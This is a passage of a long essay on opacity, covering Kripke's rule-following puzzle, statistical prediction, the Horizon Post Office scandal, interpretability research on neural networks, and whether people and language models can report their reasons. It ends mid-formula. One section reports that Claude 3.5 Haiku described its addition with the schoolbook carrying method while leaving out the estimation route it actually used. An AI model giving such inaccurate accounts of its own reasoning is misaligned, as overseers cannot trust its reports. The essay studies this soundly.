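Kripke invented an operation called "quus". If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y; otherwise it is 5. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All her past answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. When she now works out 68 + 57 and says 125, a sceptic can ask why that, rather than 5, is the right answer given what she meant by "plus" before. She could reply by building a machine that adds and pointing to it.

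The first of Kripke's two reasons why the machine would not help is that any real machine is finite. The adding machine with eight wheels will never accept a nine-digit number, so infinitely many functions agree with everything it can do and differ only on larger numbers. One more test would have exposed the faulty squaring device, but even a complete table of the adding machine's behaviour does not settle which of these functions it computes.

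The second reason is that machines malfunction. Wires melt and gears slip, and the machine then gives an answer we call mistaken. But a slipping gear is as much a physical fact about the machine as a turning one, and nothing in the machine's physical makeup determines which is its real function and which is a fault. Kripke's answer was that we decide by the program the designer intended. If the designer had wanted the gear to slip, the machine would be working perfectly when it slipped.

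The eight wheels give a more realistic example. If the user adds 1 to 99,999,999, there is no ninth wheel to take the last carry, so the machine shows 0. The wheels move the same way however we describe the machine, but the answer is wrong for an adding machine and right for a counter that starts again after 99,999,999, like the mileage counter in an old car.

The sceptic would not accept that the wheels favour addition just because every column follows the same rule and the maker could always attach a ninth. He would ask why a ninth column should follow that rule and not some other, and replying "because it should continue in the same way" assumes the answer. He could also ask what shows that the designer meant plus, if nothing about the user shows that she did. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer him. Kripke proposed, in a view he attributed to Wittgenstein, that people count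 as following a rule when their answers agree with those of their community.

A written specification is good enough for a calculator's users because they agree about what "add" requires. They can use it to settle an argument over any particular sum. Someone who found the calculator without its specification could describe every movement of the wheels and still have to guess which movements were mistakes.

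### Formulas that decide about people

Rules as explicit as a calculator's can also produce decisions about people's lives. The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared such rules with expert judgment in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A clinician predicting whether a patient will relapse can read the file and form an opinion, or she can put the facts into a formula fixed beforehand. Psychologists call the second method "mechanical" prediction, although it needs no machine. A method is mechanical if a clerk could carry it out and two clerks with the same file would always get the same result. Meehl later compared it to totalling a supermarket bill, which nobody does by looking at the trolley and guessing.

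Imagine a parole board that gives a prisoner two points for each previous conviction and one for being under 25, subtracts three for a job offer, and refuses parole at four points or more. A prisoner aged 22 with two previous convictions and no job offer scores 4 + 1 = 5, so the board refuses her. If the board publishes the formula, she can check the sum as easily as 36 + 59 and see that a job offer would have lowered her score to 2.

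However, she could follow the formula line by line and still have no good reason to accept the score, because the formula doesn't show whether a previous conviction should be worth two points. The answer 95 is correct by the rules of addition, but a parole score is useful only if prisoners with high scores do reoffend more often. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that relies on the quality of borrowers' clothes. Good clothes may go with a good income, but wearing them doesn't make anyone more creditworthy, and a borrower could buy a suit just to get a better score.

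The evidence on accuracy favours mechanical prediction. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour that had compared mechanical predictions with clinicians' predictions. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formula when they had information from an interview.

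Meehl had already identified the best argument for letting a person decide. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the formula, and no formula can include every such accident. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who could overrule a formula found too many exceptions and did worse than if they had always followed it.

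These results count against the assumption that a decision-maker has to be hard to follow to be good at predicting what people will do. In many of these studies, a sum that a clerk could do predicted better than an expert whose way of combining the facts nobody had written down. The results don't show that explicit rules are more accurate *because* people can read them, since a formula would predict equally well if it were hidden.

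### Horizon

A program can be opaque to the person it harms even if people wrote every line of it. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

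Often the money had never been missing. Mr Justice Fraser, who tried a group action by subpostmasters in the High Court, found in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. One of the faults presented in evidence came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A clerk was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen failed to move on, so she pressed "enter" again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch's accounts included £32,000, of which £24,000 did not exist. Horizon had added the four amounts correctly but should have recorded only one, so a test of its arithmetic would not have found the fault.

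Sources differ on the number of convictions. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives more than 700 between 2000 and 2015. *Technology in Disputes* (2025), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with only 90 in the previous eleven years. The higher total probably includes cases brought by other prosecutors. The steep rise might have warned the Post Office that the Horizon software was faulty, but someone who already trusted Horizon could take it as proof that the software was catching thieves. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

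Horizon was opaque to subpostmasters mostly because of secrecy, although it was also a large system that perhaps no single person fully understood. The system stored a record of the keystrokes in each branch, and Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Someone with both could have investigated a particular shortfall, but the subpostmasters had neither and saw only totals they could not explain.

### The presumption that the computer was working

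English law made her position worse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed repealing the section without replacing it, and it confirmed the proposal in 1997 (Christie, 2023). *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, traces the present rule to a paragraph of the 1997 report, in which the Commission relied on an old principle that courts presume mechanical instruments were working properly unless there is evidence that they were not.

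The repeal took effect in 2000, when the Horizon prosecutions began. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change in the Commission's consultation. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been at fault, and the prosecutor must then prove that it worked. To do this, a subpostmaster needed the error log and the keystroke records, which her opponents held.

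The presumption suits an adding machine much better than it suits Horizon. An adding machine does one thing, anyone can check its answers with a pencil, and a worn gear will usually produce obviously wrong answers. Horizon's errors were occasional and looked like ordinary shortfalls, and the branch had nothing to check them against. Kroll notes that software has far more defects than other engineered products. In fields such as aviation, he adds, engineers have to present an "assurance case", a document meant to persuade a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Because of the presumption, the Post Office did not have to present one.

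Restoring section 69 might not have been enough, though. The CPS's *Computer Records Evidence*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, mentions a House of Lords ruling that a store detective was competent to produce the rolls from her store's computerised tills as evidence. If a witness with so little technical knowledge could satisfy the court, a Post Office manager might have done so too.

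The government opened a review in January 2025. The ministry proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as accounts, and to leave out evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, which is odd, because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's signal. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for information technology, told the review that the presumption was increasingly unfit.

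Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 one of them argued for restoring the old test because defendants could not take on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box". An amendment in March would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. Parallel Parliament also records that, in the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system. Lord Beamish described convictions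 that rested on Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. The Post Office was opposing the first appeal against those convictions.

The minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure, and the amendment's sponsor withdrew it, according to Parallel Parliament. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked. The concern is serious because computers now supply evidence in many trials, including routine driving cases. In June the committee made its next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs. In September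 2026 the ministry had still not published its response to the review, and the presumption remained in place.

The draft might not cover this problem anyway. It is meant to make prosecutors comply with the existing conditions on hearsay, and under the prosecutors' guidance a computer record counts as hearsay only if it contains information that a person entered. One condition is proof that the person supplied accurate information. At Dalmellington, the clerk's figure of £8,000 was accurate, and the software produced the false figure of £24,000.

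## Why is a neural network opaque when every number in it can be read?

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight in it and repeat by hand every multiplication and addition that leads to an output. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that a network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but argues that people generally can't say what the numbers mean or how the parts work together to produce the answer.

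*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) compares a network with the program that proved the four-colour theorem. The program spent more than a month checking 1,834 diagrams of points and lines, but its programmers knew at each moment which diagram the computer was working on and how, because it followed the steps they would have followed themselves. Suppose a mathematician instead trains a network to recognise which diagrams need only four colours. It makes no mistakes in tests, and in a minute it classifies all 1,834 diagrams as needing only four colours. She knows how she trained it, since the training program is ordinary code, and she may know which diagram it is processing. But she doesn't know what procedure it uses to classify the diagram, so she can't treat its output as a proof.

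### A network with ten weights

A very small network shows what she is missing. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes one with ten weights. It takes in two numbers, one after the other, and indicates which is smaller. It has two hidden units, a and b, which both start at zero. When a number x arrives, both units change at once:

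new a = max(0, x − a + b)

new b = max(0, −x + a − b)

After the second number, the network scores "the first number is smaller" as a − b and "the second number is smaller" as b − a, and its answer is the option with the higher score.

If the numbers are 36 and 59, the first step gives a = 36 and b = 0. The second step gives a = 59 − 36 = 23. b would be −23, so it becomes 0. The scores are 23 and −23, so the network correctly picks the first number. If the numbers are reversed, the scores swap.

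We can also work out what the network does with any other pair of numbers, p and q. After the first step, a − b equals p, whether p is positive or negative. The second step therefore gives a = max(0, q − p) and b = max(0, p − q), so a − b is now q − p. The network has subtracted p from q, and the result is positive exactly when p is smaller. Someone who has followed this knows why the network gives each output, and could predict its answer for numbers nobody has tried.

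ARC's researchers chose these tidy weights by hand after studying a trained network. The trained network has the same pattern of signs but untidy weights, and the researchers calculated from those weights that it makes about one mistake in 13,000. For some inputs, it multiplies the two numbers by amounts that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so it misjudges pairs of numbers that are almost the same.

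### What gets lost as networks grow

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. A layer of n hidden units has n! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also usually leaves the outputs unchanged. Two different lists may therefore describe the same function, and this is hard to tell by reading them. A reordered spreadsheet is still readable because its columns have headings, which hidden units lack.

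The number of cases also grows, and in deeper networks it grows exponentially. Each unit passes on either a sum or zero, so the network follows different simple formulas for different inputs. ARC's researchers checked the six cases of the trained ten-weight network one by one. They think they more or less understand a 32-weight network, after using approximate symmetries to reduce the checking. They have not managed this for a 432-weight network, which picks the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. One of its 16 hidden units roughly stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and four others do related jobs. Most of the remaining 11 are densely connected to one another, and the researchers could not explain them.

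ARC has a strict standard for understanding. An explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, and the estimate has to be as good as one from testing random inputs with the same amount of computing. Someone who only wants a rough idea of how the network works might already be satisfied.

### Adding one property at a time

In 2023 Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen examined five properties that writers have blamed for the opacity of neural networks. Networks are large. They are continuous, meaning they compute with smoothly varying quantities. They are nonlinear, so a change in an input need not produce a proportional change in the output. Their weights have no set meaning, a property he called "instrumentality". They also learn incrementally, from small batches of examples in a particular order.

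Søgaard considered two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives this output for this input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data produced its weights. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in the same two ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that past patients with these symptoms had cancer.

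To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that people already find transparent and asks whether that model becomes opaque. Taking the property away from a neural network would not be a good test, because another property might keep the network opaque, just as a book on a difficult subject stays difficult after an editor shortens its sentences.

He starts with a small decision tree and a Naive Bayes classifier. The tree is a set of nested questions, such as "Is it red? If so, is it a cylinder?" The classifier counts how often each detail occurs in each class and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Suppose a bank has records of 100 borrowers who repaid, 20 of whom had missed an earlier payment, and 100 who defaulted, 60 of whom had missed one. For a new applicant who has missed a payment, the classifier compares 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for default with 0.5 × 0.2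 = 0.1 for repayment, so default is three times as likely. Anyone can check this result by redoing the counts, in any order.

Continuity and nonlinearity don't explain why neural networks are opaque, because transparent models have these properties too. Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities, and decision trees are nonlinear. The usual nonlinear step in a network resembles income tax, where nothing is due below a threshold. Søgaard chains two threshold rules into a function that is still easy to state: it returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30.

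A small model can be transparent even if its quantities have no predefined meaning. A decision tree could branch on a combined quantity, such as volume times density, and still be easy to follow. People also commonly count methods that sort data into unnamed clusters as transparent.

Size makes a model inference-opaque, according to Søgaard. A short film review might contain four favourable words and two unfavourable ones, and "these four outweigh those two" is a crude but usable explanation. In a long review, more words matter than anyone can keep in mind. But size doesn't make the model training-opaque, because each number in a huge Naive Bayes classifier is still a simple count.

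Incremental training, by contrast, contributes a great deal to training-opacity but nothing to inference-opacity. Networks begin with random weights, so by extraordinary luck one could begin with exactly the weights that another network reached through training. The two would be equally hard to read, so a network's history makes no difference to its inference-opacity. Training is harder to trace because the final weights depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway to a target. If the targets are 10 and then 0, the weight goes to 5 and then to 2.5. If they are 0 and then 10, it stays at 0 and then goes to 5. Nobody can recover the order from the final weight alone.

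| Property added | Makes the model inference-opaque? | Makes the model training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Weights without set meaning | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

If this is right, the opacity of neural networks is not unique to them. Replacing a network with an enormous decision tree would not help much.

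### Is size really the cause?

The test relies on Søgaard's own judgement of which models people can follow, because he did not try the altered models on readers. The test also adds the properties one at a time, and a critic could say that networks are opaque because they have all five at once. Søgaard replies that some networks lack one or two of the properties, and that small models can still be transparent when they combine incremental training with weights that have no set meaning. He admits he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

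A huge decision tree is less opaque than its size suggests. A balanced tree with about a million endpoints needs only 20 yes-or-no questions to reach a decision, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A bank that used one could give a refused applicant the 20 answers that led to her refusal, though nobody could take in the whole tree. A densely connected network with a million weights has no such short path, because a large share of the weights can affect each output. Repetition can also make a large machine simple. An adding machine with a thousand wheels is no harder to understand than one with eight, because every column follows the same rule.

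Søgaard suggested, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. ARC's 432-weight network is a difficult case for this hypothesis. Its weights would fit on a sheet of paper, yet specialists who worked hard on them could explain only part of what they do. Søgaard could reply that 432 weights are already too many to keep in mind, or that ARC demands more than a reason for each output. But if "small" just means "small enough to understand", no evidence could count against the hypothesis. Opacity seems to depend less on the number of weights than on how many of them a person has to consider together, and whether their joint effect follows a pattern that can be stated briefly.

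His result on incremental training also needs a qualification, because training-opacity is partly a matter of size. Anyone with a record of the order could replay the two steps of the one-weight example. Engineers can keep such records for a large network, but a million updates to a million weights come to a trillion changes.

### How it learned and what it learned

The philosopher of science Boge distinguishes not knowing *how* a network changes in response to data from not knowing *what* it has learned about the data. He argues that these are independent, because researchers can reduce one without reducing the other.

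In one of his examples, from particle physics, researchers trained networks on simulated collisions to separate the traces of a hypothetical new particle from the ordinary background. They then removed all information about one physical quantity from the data and checked how much worse the networks did. In one version of the problem, removing the particle's mass destroyed the network's ability to tell the two apart. In another, the network kept some of that ability until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew out. The researchers thus learned what the network relied on without looking at its weights.

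Another group measured how much information each layer of a network held about the inputs and the correct answers throughout training. They used patterns of dots on a sphere, which could have stood for almost anything, so their results showed something about how networks learn but nothing about any particular subject.

Boge's "how" is close to Søgaard's training-opacity. His "what" is less close to inference-opacity, because he thinks only deep networks raise this problem, whereas other large models can also be inference-opaque. He is mainly interested in whether scientists can learn about the world from a network, and to do that, they need to know which patterns in the data it has found.

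An examiner at a bank may need the same kind of knowledge. She could remove all traces of applicants' neighbourhoods from the data and see whether the refusals changed, without understanding any of the network's weights. But she would first have to suspect that neighbourhoods affected the refusals. The physicists knew what to remove because they understood the simulated data. If a network has picked up a pattern nobody has thought of, outside tests like these may never reveal it.

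### Tracing 36 + 59

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a network's internals to find such patterns and the procedures that use them. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers approach a network much as a physicist approaches the weather, since nobody designed what they are studying. The paper's criteria for a good explanation include how far it compresses the facts and whether it carries over to new cases.

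A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network by examining its units one at a time. Researchers think units respond this way because networks represent more concepts than they have units, and so spread each concept over many units. They call this *superposition*.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a way to work around the problem, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a substitute for part of a model, made up of "features", artificial units that imitate the original computation but are set up so that only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph.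 They then suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, using a substitute with 30 million features. One of the prompts was 36 + 59. To find out what the features did, they recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

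Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by several routes in parallel. One route estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another finds the final digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The final-digit route uses something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do. The estimating route has no counterpart in the adding machine, which works column by column.

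Suppressing features supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column but kept the same rough size. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results. The intervention clearly affected the final digit, but the account does not explain exactly which digit appeared.

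The same features were also active when the text contained no explicit sum. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to the year before, 1959, gives the answer, 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and replacing it with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

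The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method that schools teach. The trace is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step, but the model's explanation leaves out the rough estimate near 92 that helped produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate processes, with the explanations modelled on those in its training texts.

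### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the sum. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Much of the trouble comes from the substitute. In tests on a smaller model, the best substitute produced the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers correct for the gap when they study one prompt, but the corrections appear in the graph as errors that nobody can interpret. When they gave Haiku a garbled request to write malicious software, these errors filled most of the graph, and they could not trace why the model had refused.

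A substitute can also match the original's outputs while working differently, like the two sealed devices that both squared numbers, so the researchers test their graphs on the original model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a more direct approach of splitting the network's own weights into simple parts and using as few of them as possible to reproduce the behaviour.

The method also does not explain *attention*, the step in which a language model moves information from one word to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because "B" was the label of the correct option, but it did not show the more important step, how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

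Finally, the graphs are hard to read. Even after the researchers cut one down, it often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections, and a trained person needs an hour or two to understand it in outline. Cutting further makes the graph less accurate. For one prompt, a graph with 236 points scored 0.87 on a measure of completeness, where 1 would mean that the features accounted for everything, and a version with 27 points scored 0.58. Søgaard had predicted such a trade-off and compared it to summarising a long novel, where half a page is easier to take in than a page but leaves more out.

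### From one sum to a general mechanism

A trace of one prompt explains little about why a network behaves as it does in general. More recent work has come closer to a general explanation for addition, though in a different model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download, and identifies a group of 28 units that the model uses for ordinary sums and for questions about days and months. These are about 0.2% of the units in one part of a single layer.

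Asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the addition in pieces, by working with remainders. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account from the company where the researchers did the work, describes separate groups of units for different divisors:

- Divided by 2, both 8 and 6 leave 0, so the sum leaves 0.
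- Divided by 5, they leave 3 and 1, so the sum leaves 4.
- Divided by 10, they leave 8 and 6, which make 14, so the sum leaves 4.

These remainders fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. Another representation, based on remainders after division by 100, gives the approximate position. The model represents the months in a circle of twelve, and the researchers were surprised that it didn't count round that circle.

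Unlike the 2025 trace, this work identifies units of the actual model instead of a substitute's features, and it describes a mechanism that works across several tasks. The researchers could also change the month in the answer by changing the internal sum, but only by making the signals many times stronger than normal. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers could also build on earlier studies showing that language models represent numbers in circles, whereas nobody has comparable findings about how a network judges a loan application.

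The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (November 2025) concluded that this research was still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones, and that applying it to real-world problems was both laborious and technically infeasible. The work on Llama has made one such fragment clearer, but the fragment covers a skill that people already understood very well.

### Could better tools remove the opacity?

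These difficulties arise because the reader's time is limited, as on the practical reading of Humphreys' definition, and not because any fact is hidden in principle. A good tool could save her time by replacing millions of steps with a few that produce the same result.

The tool can only do this if the few steps exist. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists as a key assumption of the field that a simpler algorithm can explain a network's behaviour, and that a small part of the network carries it out. The assumption has held fairly well for addition, which follows a simple rule, but it may hold poorly elsewhere. A language model has learned a great many loosely related facts and habits of speech, and a complete and accurate description of them might be almost as long as its list of weights. If so, no tool could give a person a full understanding of the network, because there would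 be no short version to learn.

She might still get answers to narrower questions, such as whether an applicant's neighbourhood affected her refusal. Researchers can already answer some questions about one influence on one output. A positive finding is easier to rely on than a negative one. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

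Mathematicians can avoid this problem. Duede and Davey point out that a network can write out a proof, and an ordinary program whose workings people understand can check it. The mathematician then knows that the theorem is true, even if she doesn't know how the network found the proof. This works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step. A bank can't check a loan refusal this way because people don't agree on rules that determine who deserves a loan.

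## Can people and language models say why they decided as they did?

A bank can ask for an explanation of a loan refusal even if it can't check the decision the way one checks a proof. A loan officer or a language model will usually give one. Such an explanation is a *self-report*, a decision-maker's own statement of how it reached a decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an incomplete self-report when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

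A self-report can be accurate without drawing on special knowledge. If a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of three missed payments, a colleague who read the same file might have guessed the same reason. *Privileged access* is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. To test for it, researchers need to know both what influenced the decision and what an outsider would have said.

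### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name can answer at once but can't say how they found the answer. They thought that liking a person or choosing a job works in much the same way, except that people then offer an explanation. People base this explanation on everyday theories about what usually causes what, so it is right only when the real cause is an obvious one.

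In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

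In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence later answers. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

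Some of those explanations were probably true. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without learning the word pair, about half of those who said it after learning the pair would have said it anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. When the researchers asked directly whether the words had influenced them, about a third of the students said they probably had. But these answers did not match the pairs' actual effects. For some target words, no students reported an influence, and for others, more than twice as many reported one as the pairs had probably affected.

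People also report influences that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact. Both groups may have relied on the same theory of what makes a scene moving.

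Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these studies can't be used to estimate how often ordinary explanations fail. They also reported that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

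Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something brought the total to no more than 26%. Even participants who had unlimited time to choose between two dissimilar faces noticed at most 27% of the swaps as they happened.

Most of these participants went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few described the face they had really chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations of swapped photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with tastes and smells. Participants caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and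 no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

A listener therefore can't tell from the confidence or detail of an explanation whether it is true. The experiment does not show that people's explanations of their real choices are false, although Johansson and colleagues mention this as a radical reading. Perhaps the participants knew their reasons when they pointed but forgot them seconds later, because they had no need to remember which face they had picked.

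### Magistrates and burglars

Choosing between faces is a trivial task that nobody trains for. Magistrates in England and Wales, by contrast, decide whether a defendant should await trial at liberty or in prison. By law, they must consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence and previous convictions. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) studied individual magistrates' decisions on invented cases and whole benches' decisions on real ones. She tried to predict the decisions with two models that add up weighted facts and with a simpler rule that checks a few facts and bases the decision on one of them.

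The simpler rule best predicted the magistrates' decisions. For some magistrates, the decisive fact was one the law mentions. For others, it was a detail about the defendant or a consideration of crime control, but the magistrates did not report these "extra-legal" facts as influential. All were highly confident in their decisions. Most were also somewhat inconsistent when deciding the same case twice, which limits how accurate any self-report could be.

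The magistrates may have known more than they admitted, since they had good reason not to name a consideration that the law does not recognise. The defendant would be misinformed whether or not they knew. A false official reason could still affect later cases if the magistrates felt bound to stick to it. The philosopher Uwe Peters values stated reasons partly because they can commit people in this way.

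How wrong the magistrates were about their own reasoning also depends on which model is used to describe their decisions. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* compared the same two kinds of model on another group of judges and did not reproduce Dhami's result. The one-fact rule fitted slightly less well than the weighing model. If both models fit a judge's decisions about equally well, she is not clearly wrong when she says that she weighed several facts.

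Burglars explained their judgments rather more accurately than magistrates did. In *Simply criminal*, a study of how burglars judge whether anyone is at home, most correctly named the fact that best predicted their judgments, usually whether there was a vehicle at the house. Their answers to an open question matched the models of their judgments more closely than their ratings did. Burglars had less reason than magistrates to name the wrong fact, because no statute tells them which facts to consider.

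### Objections to the classic experiments

People in the stocking experiment denied that position had influenced their choice, but Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position itself may not have been the cause. Suppose a shopper compares the pairs from left to right, keeping the better one each time, or the one she has just looked at if they tie. With four identical pairs, she ends up with the last. Had she started from the other end, she would have chosen the pair on the far left. She is right to deny that she preferred the right-hand side, but wrong if she says that the last pair had a finer weave. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect.

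*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosopher's reply to the same experiment, distinguishes the process of deciding from the causes of that process. The shopper may know that she was comparing fabrics without knowing why she favoured the last pair. The reply also distinguishes introspection from remembering and reasoning afterwards, which the passers-by may have been doing, because the interviewer asked for their reasons only after they had announced a choice. These distinctions defend introspection against the charge that it failed, but they would not help a refused loan applicant much. If the loan officer knows that she was judging the applicant's honesty but not that his accent made him seem dishonest, her explanation will still leave out the effect of his accent, which he needs to know about.

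Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, criticise the evidence more broadly. They call the review of earlier research selective and say that "demand characteristics", hints in an experiment about what the researchers expect, could account for the results. They also reject the use of observers' agreement as evidence that participants are guessing. Participants and outsiders may give the same explanation, as they did about the messy crib, because both are guessing, or because the participants know the answer and the outsiders guess it correctly.

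Comparing people's accounts of their own decisions with outsiders' guesses is more informative when the true answer differs from person to person, because then no common theory can be right about everyone.

### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) designed such an experiment in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in the United States. In three, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described every option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, the participants rated how much each attribute had affected their choices.

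The researchers worked out from the choices how much each attribute had really counted. In the standard model, a renter gives each home the value

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

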